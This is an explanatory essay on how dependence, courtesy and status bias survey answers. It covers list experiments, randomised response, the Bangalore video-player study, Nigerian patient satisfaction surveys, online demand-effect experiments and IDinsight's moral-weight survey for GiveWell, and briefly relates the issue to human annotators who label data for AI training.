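A randomised experiment can separate fear from prior opinion. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) describes one in Kazakhstan, where about 5,000 people were randomly assigned to read or not read a reminder of government surveillance before the questions. The reminder reduced responses to sensitive questions by about three percentage points, and an assurance of privacy made no difference. So fear of the state does affect what people are willing to answer. But the experiment measured whether people answered, while the African studies looked for praise. A short reminder may also add little to the surveillance that people in an autocracy already assume.

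### Counting statements instead of confessing to one

Researchers can also try to prevent anyone from learning what a particular person thinks. In a *list experiment*, they divide respondents at random into two groups. The first group hears four harmless statements, such as "I own a radio", and each person says how many are true of them without saying which. The second group hears the same four statements plus "I trust the president."

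Suppose the first group's average count is 1.5 and the second group's is 1.9. Because respondents were assigned to the lists at random, the harmless statements should contribute about 1.5 in both groups. The extra 0.4 comes from the added statement, so about 40% of people trust the president. If 65% say they do when an interviewer asks them directly, the 25-point difference estimates misreporting.

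The method assumes that people count the sensitive statement honestly and that its presence doesn't change how they count the others. Someone in the second group who says "none" reveals that they don't trust the president, so researchers choose harmless statements that few people will find all true or all false.

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, illustrate the method with a survey of 1,927 Kenyans about vote buying in the 2007 election. One group heard four statements about ordinary campaign events, such as seeing posters. A second group heard the same four plus one about receiving money from a party or politician, and a third heard the four plus one about voting for someone because of such money. The reported counts imply that about 20% received money and about 23% voted because of it. The second share cannot really be larger than the first, but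 each estimate has a standard error of about five points, so chance easily accounts for the difference. When asked directly, people admitted to receiving money about as often as the list suggested, but fewer admitted that it had influenced their vote.

### Adding noise on purpose

*Randomised response*, from a 1965 paper by Warner, uses chance to hide each respondent's opinion. For example, a respondent draws one of ten cards without showing it to the interviewer. Seven cards read "I trust the president" and three read "I do not trust the president". The respondent says only "true" or "false", so the interviewer does not know which statement the answer refers to.

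Let T be the share of people who trust the president, p the share of cards with the first statement, and y the share of respondents who say "true". People who trust the president say "true" when they draw the first kind of card, and people who don't say "true" when they draw the second, so

y = pT + (1 − p)(1 − T)

Multiplying out gives y = (2p − 1)T + (1 − p), and solving for T gives

T = (y − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

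With p = 0.7, if 46% of respondents say "true", then T = (0.46 − 0.30)/0.40 = 0.40. The researcher learns that about 40% trust the president without knowing who they are. If the two kinds of card were equally common, p would be 0.5 and the denominator would be zero. The answers would then be perfectly private but contain no information about trust in the president.

With seven cards against three, privacy is incomplete. An interviewer who knew the overall figure would give any respondent a 40% chance of trusting the president before hearing an answer, and a 0.12/0.54, or 22%, chance after hearing "false". A nervous respondent may sense this and prefer to say "true". If one person in ten says "true" whatever the card, y rises to 0.9 × 0.46 + 0.1 = 0.514, and the estimate rises from 40% to 53.5%. A small share of respondents who ignore their cards can therefore undo much of the method's benefit,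 and the researcher cannot detect this from the total.

Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Social Desirability Atlas* that common remedies for misreporting can fail by confusing people or making a question seem more sensitive. An interviewer who brings out a pack of cards to ask about the president suggests to the respondent that the answer might be dangerous.

### The usual size of misreporting

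Blair and colleagues tried to collect every list experiment carried out by the end of 2017. They found 487 and could compare 264 of them with direct questions on topics where the original researchers expected misreporting. They concluded that misreporting is typically smaller than ten percentage points, though it varies a lot by topic. The table gives the average difference between direct questions and list experiments, including figures from *Errata*, a list of corrections to the review. A positive number means more people agreed when asked directly.

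| Topic | Studies | Direct minus list, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | 21 | +14.2 | +7 to +21 |
| Criticism of authoritarian regimes | 13 | −8 | −16 to 0 |
| Vote buying | 19 | −8.4 | −13.3 to −3.7 |
| Voting in an election | 10 | +7 | −1 to +14 |
| Racial prejudice | 9 | +4 | −2.4 to +9.5 |
| Religious prejudice | 12 | −1 | −7 to +4 |

Average misreporting is largest on questions where the state might punish the wrong answer. Where the main risk is embarrassment, as with prejudice, the review found almost none. This fits Blair and colleagues' theory that bias requires four conditions: the respondent has a person or organisation in mind, thinks it could learn the answer, thinks it prefers a particular answer, and expects bad consequences for giving another. All four can easily hold when the respondent depends on the collector. The sponsor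 studies mainly vary the second condition, because respondents who think the government sent the interviewer have more reason to expect it to learn their answers.

Studies vary widely around the average of 14.2 points, and the middle half would be expected to show between 4.5 and 23.9. In China, a list experiment estimated support for the Communist Party at 50% to 70%, while traditional surveys report about 90%, according to the University of Southern California's Dornsife College. In Russia, Tannenberg notes, one team using list experiments estimated President Putin's approval at about ten points below the figure from direct questioning, and another study found electoral support for him inflated by about 20 points. Support often remains high even after such corrections.

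These averages could be too high or too low. Many scholars told Blair and colleagues that they had found nothing in a list experiment and had not tried to publish it, which could make published differences too large. But if people in an autocracy think the state is monitoring even a list experiment, they will inflate the list count as well as the direct answer, and the difference between the two will understate misreporting.

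### What privacy costs in sample size

Both methods hide individual answers by adding noise, and only a larger sample can average that noise out. In a list experiment, only half the respondents hear the sensitive statement, and their answers to it are combined with their answers about radios and posters. Using typical values from past studies, Blair and colleagues calculated that 2,000 respondents give a standard error of 4.09 points with a list experiment and 1.10 with a direct question. Variance is the square of the standard error, so the list experiment's is about 14 times as large, and it would need about 28,000 respondents to match the precision of 2,000 direct answers.

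Randomised response is costly too. Its standard error is

√(y(1 − y)/n) / (2p − 1)

With the cards above and 1,000 respondents, that comes to 3.9 points, compared with 1.5 for candid answers to a direct question. The researcher needs about six and a half times as many people to get the same precision.

A slightly biased answer can therefore be more accurate on average than an unbiased but noisy one. The *Errata* put the break-even point at 5.6 points of misreporting with 1,000 respondents and 3.9 with 2,000. Below that, a researcher who wants one good estimate should ask directly. Having everyone answer two lists, with the sensitive statement on only one of them, cuts the variance by about half.

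Testing whether more dependent people misreport more is harder, because it requires comparing groups. Even for a simple difference in views between two groups, a list experiment with 2,000 respondents has an 80% chance of detecting the difference only if it is about 20 points. Comparing how much each group misreports also takes very large samples, so a landlord with 1,000 tenants could not use this method to find out whether those in arrears soften their answers by five or ten points more than the rest.

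### A sincere answer that dependence has shaped

List experiments and randomised response hide an answer from the interviewer, the neighbours and the state, but not from the person who gives it. Blair and colleagues point out that these methods therefore cannot remove bias that comes from respondents protecting their self-image. Blair and colleagues also assume that each person has one true attitude, which the direct question either captures or misses. The method does not cover where that attitude came from.

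Hiding a person's answer from the collector can remove their reason to please it. But if years of dependence have changed what the person thinks, they will report the changed view as readily on a secret ballot as in public.

In the example, 65% claim to trust the president and the list experiment finds 40%. Suppose that only 20% would trust the president if they had always had independent news and could lose nothing by disagreeing. The experiment detects the 25 points of misreporting but not the other 20 points, because those people mean what they say. If the fear disappeared but the effect of the news did not, the direct question and the list experiment would both find 40%, and a researcher would report no bias.

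Calvo and colleagues suggest that people in the African data who name the government as the survey's sponsor praise it partly because they hear the official line and little that contradicts it. If so, their trust is sincere, and a list experiment would confirm it. To find out whether they would still trust the president if they were better informed, a researcher would have to change what they know or what they depend on, and then ask again.

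## Judging a device in front of its maker

People sometimes tell a collector what it wants to hear even when it has no power over them. To measure how much flattery comes from courtesy and status alone, researchers need respondents who don't depend on the person asking. In *Yours is Better!*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) interviewed 450 men in Bangalore who didn't depend on them, for two or three minutes each, about video on mobile phones.

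Of these men, 250 drove auto rickshaws, which are three-wheeled taxis, and usually earned $5 to $10 a day. The other 200 were students at the Indian Institute of Science, an elite graduate institute. Two women, both graduate students, interviewed the men. One was a white English speaker who had been in the city for about a month. The other was an Indian woman who had grown up in the neighbourhood and spoke Kannada, the local language. She hailed the rickshaws from the roadside and stayed to translate when the foreign interviewer questioned the drivers, who spoke little English. The institute's students did not need a translator.

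The interviewer showed each man two identical smartphones. She said she was trying to improve video players, pointed to one phone and told him it used "my new player". Both phones then played a 21-second clip from a popular local music video, in random order. She asked for his honest opinion on which looked better, or whether they looked the same, and then asked why.

In the first experiment the two clips were identical, and so were the players. Fifty men took part in each condition.

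| Respondents and interviewer | Preferred the interviewer's phone | Preferred the other phone | Said they looked the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, foreign interviewer with translator | 35 | 7 | 8 |
| Drivers, local interviewer | 19 | 9 | 22 |
| Students, foreign interviewer | 25 | 11 | 14 |
| Students, local interviewer | 24 | 14 | 12 |
| All | 103 | 41 | 56 |

The right answer was that they looked the same, but only 56 of the 200 men gave it. Those who chose a phone were about 2.5 times as likely to choose the interviewer's as the other one. The ratio was five to one when the foreign interviewer questioned drivers. It was 1.7 to one when the local interviewer questioned students, which is close enough to even that it could be due to chance.

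These ratios leave out everyone who said the clips looked the same. On the ratios alone, the gap between the two interviewers' results with drivers could also be due to chance (p = 0.13). But 22 drivers gave the "same" answer to the local interviewer, and only eight gave it to the foreign interviewer. Of all the drivers each interviewer asked, 70% chose the foreign interviewer's phone and 38% chose the local interviewer's, a gap of about three standard errors. Dell and colleagues left the "same" answers for later work, though they suspected that some came from men who would otherwise have picked the other phone and were being half polite.

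### A visibly worse video

In the second experiment, one clip was plainly worse than the other. The researchers cut its resolution from 640 by 480 pixels to 120 by 90, which leaves about one pixel in 28, and halved its frame rate. Some men judged the two clips without hearing that the interviewer had any connection to either. She told the rest that the phone with the worse clip was the one with her player.

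| Respondents and interviewer | Preferred the bad clip | Preferred the good clip | Said they looked the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, no link to the interviewer | 4 | 38 | 8 |
| Drivers, local interviewer's player | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| Drivers, foreign interviewer's player, with translator | 27 | 19 | 4 |
| Students, no link to the interviewer | 1 | 47 | 2 |
| Students, foreign interviewer's player | 10 | 38 | 2 |

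A team that sent only the foreign interviewer would have concluded that drivers slightly preferred the bad clip, while a team that sent only the local one would have concluded the opposite. The 27 to 19 majority with the foreign interviewer could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that drivers as a group preferred the worse clip. But the number of drivers who picked that clip rose from four to 27 with the foreign interviewer and from four to 18 with the local one, and both increases are far too large to be chance. Students were swayed less, but one in five still picked a clip that almost nobody had picked when it wasn't the interviewer's.

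None of these men needed anything from the interviewer, a stranger who would be gone in three minutes and had no say over their fares or degrees. In the first experiment, the researchers offered drivers a gift worth about a dollar, but they stopped before the second because so many drivers had refused it. The students got only thanks. In the first section's model, these men gave weight to pleasing the collector (λ) even though they expected no loss from displeasing her. A tenant answering a landlord may feel the same courtesy and also be afraid.

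The study is less clear about why the foreign interviewer had more effect. She came with a translator, so drivers faced two people instead of one, and Dell and colleagues say they cannot separate the translator's effect from that of status. There was only one interviewer of each kind, so any difference in their manner would look like an effect of status. Both were women, and all the respondents were men. The effect might also be reversed elsewhere. In India white visitors often receive special treatment, but the researchers cite work from rural Kenya in which people met outsiders with suspicion.

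### Polite or persuaded

The men gave reasons, some of them technical. One student who had watched the same clip twice praised the interviewer's player for "a better frame rate". Another participant said he had given his honest opinion and added, "please don't be cross with me if it wasn't the right one". Dell and colleagues conclude that the men seemed to really believe the interviewer's player was better and were not hiding a different view.

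The comments are weaker evidence for this than they look. The interviewer asked everyone why, so a man who had praised her phone out of politeness then had to invent a reason, and a graduate student in science could invent a plausible one. On the other hand, she had called her player "new", and people reasonably expect a new version to be better, so a man who expected a sharper picture may have seen one. That expectation has nothing to do with pleasing anybody, and it could account for part of the bias with both interviewers. It doesn't so easily explain why drivers responded more to the foreign interviewer, unless they also thought that a foreign computer scientist would build a better player. That would be the kind of deference in which a person adopts someone else's judgment.

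Secret answers would help separate these explanations. If each man had dropped a token into one of two boxes while the interviewer looked away, those who were being polite could have chosen the clip they liked, while those she had persuaded would still have chosen hers. As a simpler precaution, Dell and colleagues recommend that interviewers avoid associating themselves with any particular product. They also advise asking for facts instead of opinions where possible.

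Another possible remedy is to tell respondents that other people have already criticised the product. *You Can Always Do Better!* (Vashistha, Okeke and colleagues, 2018) examines how this influence, known as social proof, affects response bias. Criticism from others could make candour feel safe, but it could also suggest that the researcher is looking for complaints. Take a respondent whose real score is 5 and who gives half as much weight to pleasing the researcher as to candour (λ = 0.5). If she thinks he hopes for a 9, she reports (5 + 4.5)/1.5, or 6.3. If she has read a string of complaints and thinks he hopes for a 2, she reports (5 + 1)/1.5, or 4. The second answer is more critical, but it understates her real score. A researcher who showed praise to half the respondents and criticism to the other half would at least learn how much such cues can shift their answers.

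### Clean clinics and dirty clinics

Patients depend on a clinic in a way the rickshaw drivers did not depend on the interviewer. Surveys in poorer countries often read patients a list of favourable statements and ask whether they agree. In *Bias in patient satisfaction surveys* (2018), Dunsch, Evans and colleagues tested this practice with more than 2,200 patients in Nigeria. They randomly assigned some patients to hear the usual positive statements, such as "The health facility is clean", and others to hear negative ones, such as "The health facility is dirty". Agreeing with a positive statement or disagreeing with a negative one counted as satisfaction.

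Wording the statements negatively instead of positively reduced the share of satisfied answers from 95% to 87%. David Evans, one of the researchers, reports in the World Bank's *Pitfalls of Patient Satisfaction Surveys and How to Avoid Them* that satisfaction fell on ten of the eleven items. The largest drop was on laboratory fees, where 88% agreed that the fees were reasonable but only 69% disagreed that they were too expensive.

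It is tempting to read 87% as the true figure and 95% as the inflated one, but a simple model shows why that may be wrong. Suppose that a share a of patients agree with whatever they hear, and that a share s of the others are satisfied and answer truthfully. Measured satisfaction is then

positive wording: a + (1 − a)s

negative wording: (1 − a)s

The difference between the two is a, so 8% of patients agree with everything, and s = 0.87/0.92, or about 95%. If the agreeable patients are as satisfied as the others, the positive wording is almost exactly right, because when nearly everyone is satisfied, agreeing with praise is usually the correct answer. For laboratory fees, the same calculation gives 0.69/0.81, or 85%, still much closer to the positive wording's 88%.

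The model leaves out the patient who is afraid of offending the clinic. She agrees that it is clean and disagrees that it is dirty. Both answers count as satisfied, so comparing them does not reveal her fear. Dunsch and colleagues conclude that high reported satisfaction probably overstates the quality of care. They may well be right, but better evidence comes from other studies. Evans describes another Nigerian survey in which at least 90% of patients agreed with each of 20 favourable statements, and shortages of drugs, electricity or equipment did not lower satisfaction. In Paraguay, researchers who waited a few days and asked patients at home found satisfaction 40% lower than at the clinic. Patients at home may feel freer to complain, although by then they also know whether the treatment worked.

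*Does it matter whether the recipient of patient questionnaires in general practice*, published in 2008, reports a randomised trial in British general practice. The researchers told some patients that their questionnaires would go to their own doctor and others that they would go to an independent researcher. Reported satisfaction did not differ between the groups, but the researchers found some differences on more detailed questions about the patients' own behaviour, which they attributed to social desirability bias.

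This counts against the idea that dependence alone inflates reported satisfaction. But the trial used questionnaires, whereas most Nigerian surveys of maternity patients use interviewers, according to the review *Measurement, determinants and outcomes of maternal care satisfaction in Nigeria*. British patients may also have less to lose by displeasing a doctor. A 2026 study of Syrians using mental health services, *Psychometric and qualitative assessment of the Client Satisfaction Questionnaire-8 (CSQ-8)*, suggests that patients with few services to choose from may hold back criticism for fear of losing access to care.

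### Online experiments that find little

Economists and political scientists have tested demand effects on a much larger scale, mostly online, and have usually found them to be small. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, ran seven experiments with about 19,000 people. Most came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant did one of eleven standard tasks, such as deciding how much of a sum of money to give to a stranger or invest in a risky project.

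Researchers can't observe how much participants already adjust their choices to please them, so De Quidt and colleagues pushed those choices in both directions. They told some participants, "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will invest more", and told others the same with "less". If these hints are stronger than anything participants would have guessed unaided, the average choice they would have made without any wish to please lies between the two groups' averages. The distance between those averages is then the most that the wish to please could have distorted the original result.

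That distance averaged 0.13 standard deviations, and for most tasks it was not distinguishable from zero. If choices follow a bell curve, a typical person told "more" would rank above about 55% of those told "less", compared with 50% if there were no effect. The researchers also tried a much stronger message, which told people "You will do us a favor" if they invested more (or less) than they normally would. This moved the groups 0.6 standard deviations apart on average, ranging from 0.23 to 1.06 across tasks. With that message, a typical person told "more" would rank above about 73% of those told "less".

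Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, asked whether participants help researchers confirm their hypotheses. They repeated five well-known experiments with more than 12,000 survey respondents and told a random subset of them what the researchers expected to find. In one experiment, people chose between news items from outlets such as Fox News and MSNBC, and some first read that researchers expected them to favour outlets friendly to their own party. Across the five experiments, telling participants the hypothesis did not make the results fit it better.

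Some participants also heard they would get a 25-cent bonus if their answers supported the theory. On Mechanical Turk, this offer increased the measured effect by 14 percentage points in an experiment about attacking a hypothetical country and by five points, a borderline result, in one about welfare. The offer made no difference among people recruited by the survey company Qualtrics.

Many of these participants may not have been reading. About a third could pick out the right hypothesis from a list without being told it, and stating it explicitly raised this share by only 14 to 19 points in the first survey. The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) reports an objection from a researcher named Sood that inattention explains the null result. The arithmetic supports this, because if the statement informed an extra 19% of people and each of them shifted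 by 10 points, the average would move by less than two points, which would be hard to detect in these surveys. Mummolo and Peterson also think inattention protects surveys from demand effects, but they count it as a reason for confidence. That is fair for someone running the same kind of survey, but it doesn't extend to a tenant answering a caller from her landlord, because she is presumably paying attention.

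Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) partly answer the objection in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*. They recruited 2,254 people through Prolific, another site for paid participants, and gave some of them hints about the hypothesis. The hints did not change participants' behaviour, moral judgments or attitudes. At least some participants were paying attention, because the hints did change what people believed the study was about.

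Even strong requests have had limited effects. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) used the "do us a favor" message on 236 undergraduates and on larger samples from Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They tried to overturn well-established findings by asking for low answers in one condition and high answers in the other. Undergraduates usually pay more than a dollar for a one-in-ten chance of winning $10. Those asked for lower amounts paid $1.74 on average, compared with about $1.87 across all the groups. No established difference disappeared or reversed, though in the large online samples the researchers could create a difference where none should exist.

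If two groups flatter researchers equally, the flattery cancels out when the researchers compare the groups, just as an annotator's inflated scores cancel out when she compares two answers. Mummolo and Peterson measured differences between groups, so they would have got the same null result even if all their participants had been flattering them equally. A landlord or a clinic that reports an average score has no second group to compare it with, so any flattery stays in the average.

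*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pools 252 results from 52 studies in which researchers told participants what they expected. On average, answers moved 0.21 standard deviations towards the stated hypothesis, but the results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a shift of 0.89 towards it to one of 0.46 away from it. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread that the meta-analysis estimates, about a quarter of them are shifts away from the hypothesis. Knowing that a respondent has guessed a study's purpose is therefore a weak guide to which way her answer will move. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), is more reassuring. It concludes that the potential impact of these effects is limited and that good design normally deals with them.

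### A street and a screen

The effects in Bangalore were much larger than these, and a rough conversion shows by how much. The odds that a driver chose the bad clip over the good one were 4 to 38 when the interviewer had no link to it and 27 to 19 when it was the foreign interviewer's. The second odds are 13.5 times the first. Multiplying the natural logarithm of that ratio by √3/π, a standard way to turn odds into standard deviations, gives

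0.55 × ln(13.5) ≈ 1.4

The same calculation for the local interviewer gives about 1.0. Online, the explicit request for a favour produced 0.6, and that figure includes pushes in both directions. The conversion ignores drivers who saw no difference, and the estimates are imprecise because each group had only 50 men. But the gap is too wide for these problems to explain.

Drivers in Bangalore lost nothing by praising the wrong phone, whereas participants in an economics task keep less money if they give more away. This difference can't be the main explanation, though, because most of Mummolo and Peterson's questions asked for opinions, which respondents could also change without losing anything.

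Face-to-face contact is a more likely reason. The driver had to tell a woman standing beside his rickshaw that her work was worse, whereas an online participant only has to go against a sentence on a screen. Winichakul and colleagues also ran their virtual laboratory sessions with undergraduates online, so those sessions don't show the effect of meeting in person. But contact between near equals may have little effect by itself, as the weak result for students and the local interviewer suggests. The largest effects came when contact was combined with a wide gap in status and the use of a translator, which makes them harder to interpret.

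The interview and the online study also differ in anonymity. The interviewer could link the answer to the driver while standing there, while a researcher reading thousands of online responses is unlikely to think about any one person. In practice, anonymity and contact usually change together, and none of these experiments separates their effects.

The men in Bangalore had nothing at stake, so a large bias doesn't require material need. The online experiments can't show whether need would add to the bias. The World Bank's *more experimenter demand effects*, a blog post on the work of de Quidt and colleagues, points out that the sums in their tasks were trivial and that participants never met the researchers or expected anything from them later. People in an aid programme may have received life-changing amounts of money from the officials who question them, and may hope for more. The post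 gives the example of firms in a business plan programme that exaggerated to the government how many people they employed. It also mentions a programme that paid families to keep children in school, where people overstated attendance, but families outside the programme did so more. Hope of future benefits might explain that result, though embarrassment would too.

Annotation for AI training shares some of these conditions. An annotator who works through a website seldom meets the people who will use her labels, so courtesy and visible status should matter less than they did in Bangalore. However, her answers are usually traceable to her account, and she needs the work. The Mechanical Turk participants in the online experiments were in a milder version of this position. De Quidt and colleagues accepted only workers with an approval rating above 95% and more than 500 completed tasks, and workers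 whom clients reject too often lose access to such jobs. Small hints still had little effect on them, but the hints only indicated what the researchers expected, and workers earned nothing extra for following them. A company that buys labels tells annotators which answers it wants and may reject work that departs from those instructions. This is closer to the request for a favour and the 25-cent bonus, which did influence Mechanical Turk workers, than to the hints.

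## Poor households asked to weigh lives against income

The rickshaw drivers in Bangalore flattered a stranger who could do nothing for them. A poor family asked by a stranger about aid programmes may suspect that a programme depends on their answer, and some donors do now allocate money partly on the basis of such answers.

GiveWell, a nonprofit, recommends charities to donors. Some of these charities prevent deaths, for instance by giving out mosquito nets, while others, such as GiveDirectly, give cash to poor households. GiveWell compares them using *moral weights*. A weight of 50 means that preventing one death does as much good as doubling 50 people's consumption for a year. GiveWell used to base the weights on the median of its staff's views. In August 2019 the weights were 48 for the death of a child under five and 85 for the death of anyone older, according to GiveWell's *Research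 on Moral Weights* (2019).

By then GiveWell had paid IDinsight, a research and advisory organisation, to survey people like those the charities serve. Between May and September 2019, IDinsight interviewed 1,820 low-income people in two counties of Kenya and two districts of Ghana. On average they lived on about $297 a year, and more than half could not read and write.

### Three ways of asking

One method estimates the *value of a statistical life* (VSL), which economists use to compare safety with money. Suppose each of 1,000 people would pay $40 to cut their own risk of dying by 1 in 1,000. Together they would pay $40,000, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the VSL is $40,000. For one person,

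VSL = amount the person would pay / reduction in their risk of dying

Redfern, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods*, describe how interviewers asked people with little schooling to weigh the risk of death against income. The interviewers first taught and tested simple probability, using pictures, lotteries and dangerous roads. Then they described a rare new disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over the next ten years. A new medicine would cut the risk to 15 in 1,000, but the public clinic did not stock it. They asked respondents how much they would pay for it, little by little, over the ten years. Parents and carers also answered for one of their children. The average answer was about $204 for a child under five, and dividing by the 5-in-1,000 reduction gives a value of statistical life (VSL) of about $40,800. For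 people aged five and over, the average answer was $169, which gives a VSL of $33,800. These figures leave out about a third of respondents, who failed the probability tests.

IDinsight also asked people to choose between programmes as if they were deciding for their community. In one question, programme A saves six children under five and gives $1,000 each to five families, while programme B saves five children and gives $1,000 each to ten families. Someone who picks A gives up five cash transfers to save one more child, so she values that life at more than $5,000. The interviewer then added transfers to B until she switched or the offer reached $10 million.

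The researchers assumed that everyone had the same preferences and fitted this equation to the choices:

P(choosing A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(aL + bC))

L is how many more lives A saves than B, and C is how many more transfers it gives. C is negative when B gives more. A person is equally likely to choose either programme when aL + bC = 0, so one life is worth a/b transfers. The estimate was 91 transfers, or about $91,000.

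In the third method, respondents chose between a programme that would save 300 children under five and one that would save 500 people aged 19 to 40. Someone who chose the children treated one child's life as worth at least 1.67 adult lives.

### Higher values than the staff had given

IDinsight turned these dollar values into moral weights by dividing them by $286, roughly what a GiveDirectly recipient consumes in a year.

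| Source of the weight | Death under five | Death at five or over |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell staff median, August 2019 | 48 | 85 |
| Survey: what people would pay | 143 | 118 |
| Survey: choices between programmes | 318 | 167 |

Researchers had usually estimated such values for poor countries by scaling down figures from rich ones. Under a common rule, VSL falls faster than income, so someone with a tenth of the income is assigned about a thirtieth of the VSL. Applied to an American VSL of $9.4 million, this rule gives about $14,000 for the people surveyed, after adjusting for local prices. Redfern and colleagues' central estimate for adults, adjusted in the same way, was $78,577. But two simpler rules, which multiply income per head by 100 or 160, give $76,000 and $121,000, so the survey's estimate is high only compared with the first rule's.

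Respondents also put more weight on young children, whereas GiveWell's staff had put more on older people. The ratio was 1.2 to one in what people would pay and 1.9 to one in their choices between age groups. The second figure leaves out people over 40, because including them produced a negative value for their lives. Redfern and colleagues do not take the negative value literally. Respondents almost always chose the younger group, which left little information for the estimate, and nobody they interviewed argued that older people's deaths were a good thing.

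### Hypothetical medicine and small risks

Only 34% of respondents correctly said on their first attempt that a road with a 1 in 100 risk of death is more dangerous than one with a 2 in 1,000 risk. This matters because VSL is the amount people would pay divided by the reduction in risk. In an early trial, IDinsight made the imaginary medicine 30 times as effective, and people offered only about twice as much. For example, paying $200 to remove a risk of 5 in 1,000 would imply a VSL of $40,000, while paying $400 to remove a risk of 150 in 1,000 would imply about $2,700. The VSL therefore depends heavily on the risk the researchers choose. GiveWell acknowledges this and notes that surveys in rich countries have a similar problem.

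The main survey shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Respondents who priced both a 5-in-1,000 and a 10-in-1,000 risk reduction offered an average of $393 for the smaller one and nearly twice as much, $361 more, for the larger one, after adjusting for local prices. But people who heard about the larger reduction first offered only $216 more than people who heard about the smaller one first. Many respondents may have based their second answer on their first, which would make them look more sensitive to risk than they were.

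Respondents didn't have to pay the sums they named, so they could be generous. Other errors made the answers too low. Although the interviewers offered instalments, some people named only what they could afford at the time. Others gave the usual price of medicine, and several said they would pay less for a child because children's medicine is normally cheaper, so their answers are weak evidence of how much they value the child.

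IDinsight's *Beneficiary Preferences Pilot* (2018) shows how much a question's wording can change the answer. When interviewers asked how much a village leader should spend to cure a one-year-old of a fatal disease, the median answer was $1,000. When they asked whether a donor should cure a one-year-old or give $1,000 each to a growing number of families, the median respondent still chose the cure at the maximum total of $10 million, 10,000 times the first answer. Both answers may be sincere, because a village that spends its budget on one child has less for everything else, while a donor's money seems to come from outside. But GiveWell needs a single exchange rate between lives and income.

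### People who would not trade

In the main survey, 38% of respondents chose to save more children however much cash the other programme gave, 8% always chose the cash, and 54% switched at some point. The people who never switched have a large effect on the average. The estimated value of a child's life was $200,877 in Ghana, where they made up 52% of respondents, and $14,499 in Kenya, where they made up 24%. The standard errors were several times as large as the estimates, so neither figure is reliable on its own.

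Some of these people refused to weigh lives against money. A woman in Migori, Kenya, said, "Life is very important and cannot be valued using cash." If she would stand by that on reflection, her refusal expresses her values, and converting it into a very large sum of money misrepresents it. GiveWell still has to divide a budget, so it cannot follow her principle fully.

Other respondents based their choices on their opinion of cash programmes. IDinsight's *Beneficiary Profiles* (2019) includes an interview with a Ghanaian woman, called Patience in the report, who chose a health programme and thought families would spend cash on alcohol and food. She said she would probably waste the money herself and would rather have fertiliser. Her choice doesn't show how she would weigh a life against a real improvement in a family's income.

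A Kenyan night guard called Ali weighed lives against income differently depending on how the question was put. He said he would spend $10,000 on cash transfers instead of mosquito nets, because "Poverty is a disease that is worse than malaria." But when the interviewer described one very sick child and asked whether to save the child or help the rest of the family, he chose the child. His own 12-year-old daughter had died the year before. Nets lower the risk for many children, and nobody knows which of them would have died without one, so Ali's first answer is closer to the choice GiveWell faces. The survey's programme questions were about lives saved, which makes them closer to the question about the sick child.

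Social desirability bias could also explain some refusals, since choosing cash over a child's life may look callous. GiveWell points out that the high values are hard to reconcile with how little people in poor countries spend on preventive medicine. When IDinsight asked respondents to place their lives on a ladder from worst to best, they described the rungs mostly in terms of money and possessions and seldom mentioned health. This suggests income matters more to them than their programme choices imply, although a person can want more income and still think saving a child comes first.

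### Who respondents thought was asking

Afrobarometer asks respondents who they think sent the interviewer. Redfern and colleagues report no such question, so nobody can compare the answers of people who did and did not expect aid. IDinsight knew that expectations could matter, and it kept its 2018 pilot out of Busia and Siaya, two counties in western Kenya, because people there often answer surveys about aid.

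The main survey may have looked like the start of an aid programme. Community leaders ranked households by wealth, and interviewers then visited the poorer ones to score their poverty. A charity called Village Enterprise has used the same two steps to choose whom to help. The interviewers said they would come back, and when they did, they asked whether the community would do better with cash or with saved lives.

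Respondents who expected a programme might have answered to get the one they wanted. Few can have done this to get cash, since only 8% always chose it. Others may have favoured saving children because they guessed that a charity would want to hear that, which would be a demand effect. In the medicine question, anyone who thought the answer would set a real price had a reason to name a low one. The two methods may therefore be biased in opposite directions, and averaging them, as IDinsight did for its headline figures, would not reliably remove the error.

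The respondents resembled the people whom GiveWell's recommended charities help, but IDinsight did not draw them from those charities' recipients. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Beneficiary Preferences Survey (2019)* says they "are not literally beneficiaries". This considerably weakens the case that respondents depended on GiveWell, which had no payment or service to take away from someone who gave an unwelcome answer. GiveWell could steer money towards or away from places like theirs, but one person's answer would hardly affect that.

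Some respondents may have believed otherwise and adjusted their answers. Still, the survey can't show how real recipients would answer the charity that supports them, because a family waiting for its next cash payment has more to lose than anyone IDinsight interviewed.

### A helmet or the money

Economists who distrust hypothetical answers look at *revealed preference*, which they infer from people's real choices. Killeen (2025), in *A New Experimental Method for Estimating Demand for Non-market Goods*, used motorcycle helmets to estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) for people in Nairobi. Motorcycle taxis are dangerous, but very few passengers wear helmets. Surveyors approached passengers at motorcycle taxi stands and completed 1,571 surveys.

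Killeen told one random group of passengers that helmets cut the risk of dying by 42% and another that they cut it by 70%, both figures from published studies. A comparison group heard neither figure. Passengers then estimated their own risk and how much a helmet would reduce it.

Finally, each passenger named the smallest sum they would accept instead of a free helmet. The surveyor then revealed a random amount between 5 and 600 shillings. Passengers got the cash if it was at least the sum they had named, and otherwise they got the helmet. Suppose a woman values the helmet at 300 shillings but says 400. If the random amount is 350, she gets the helmet when she would have preferred the money, so she does best to answer honestly.

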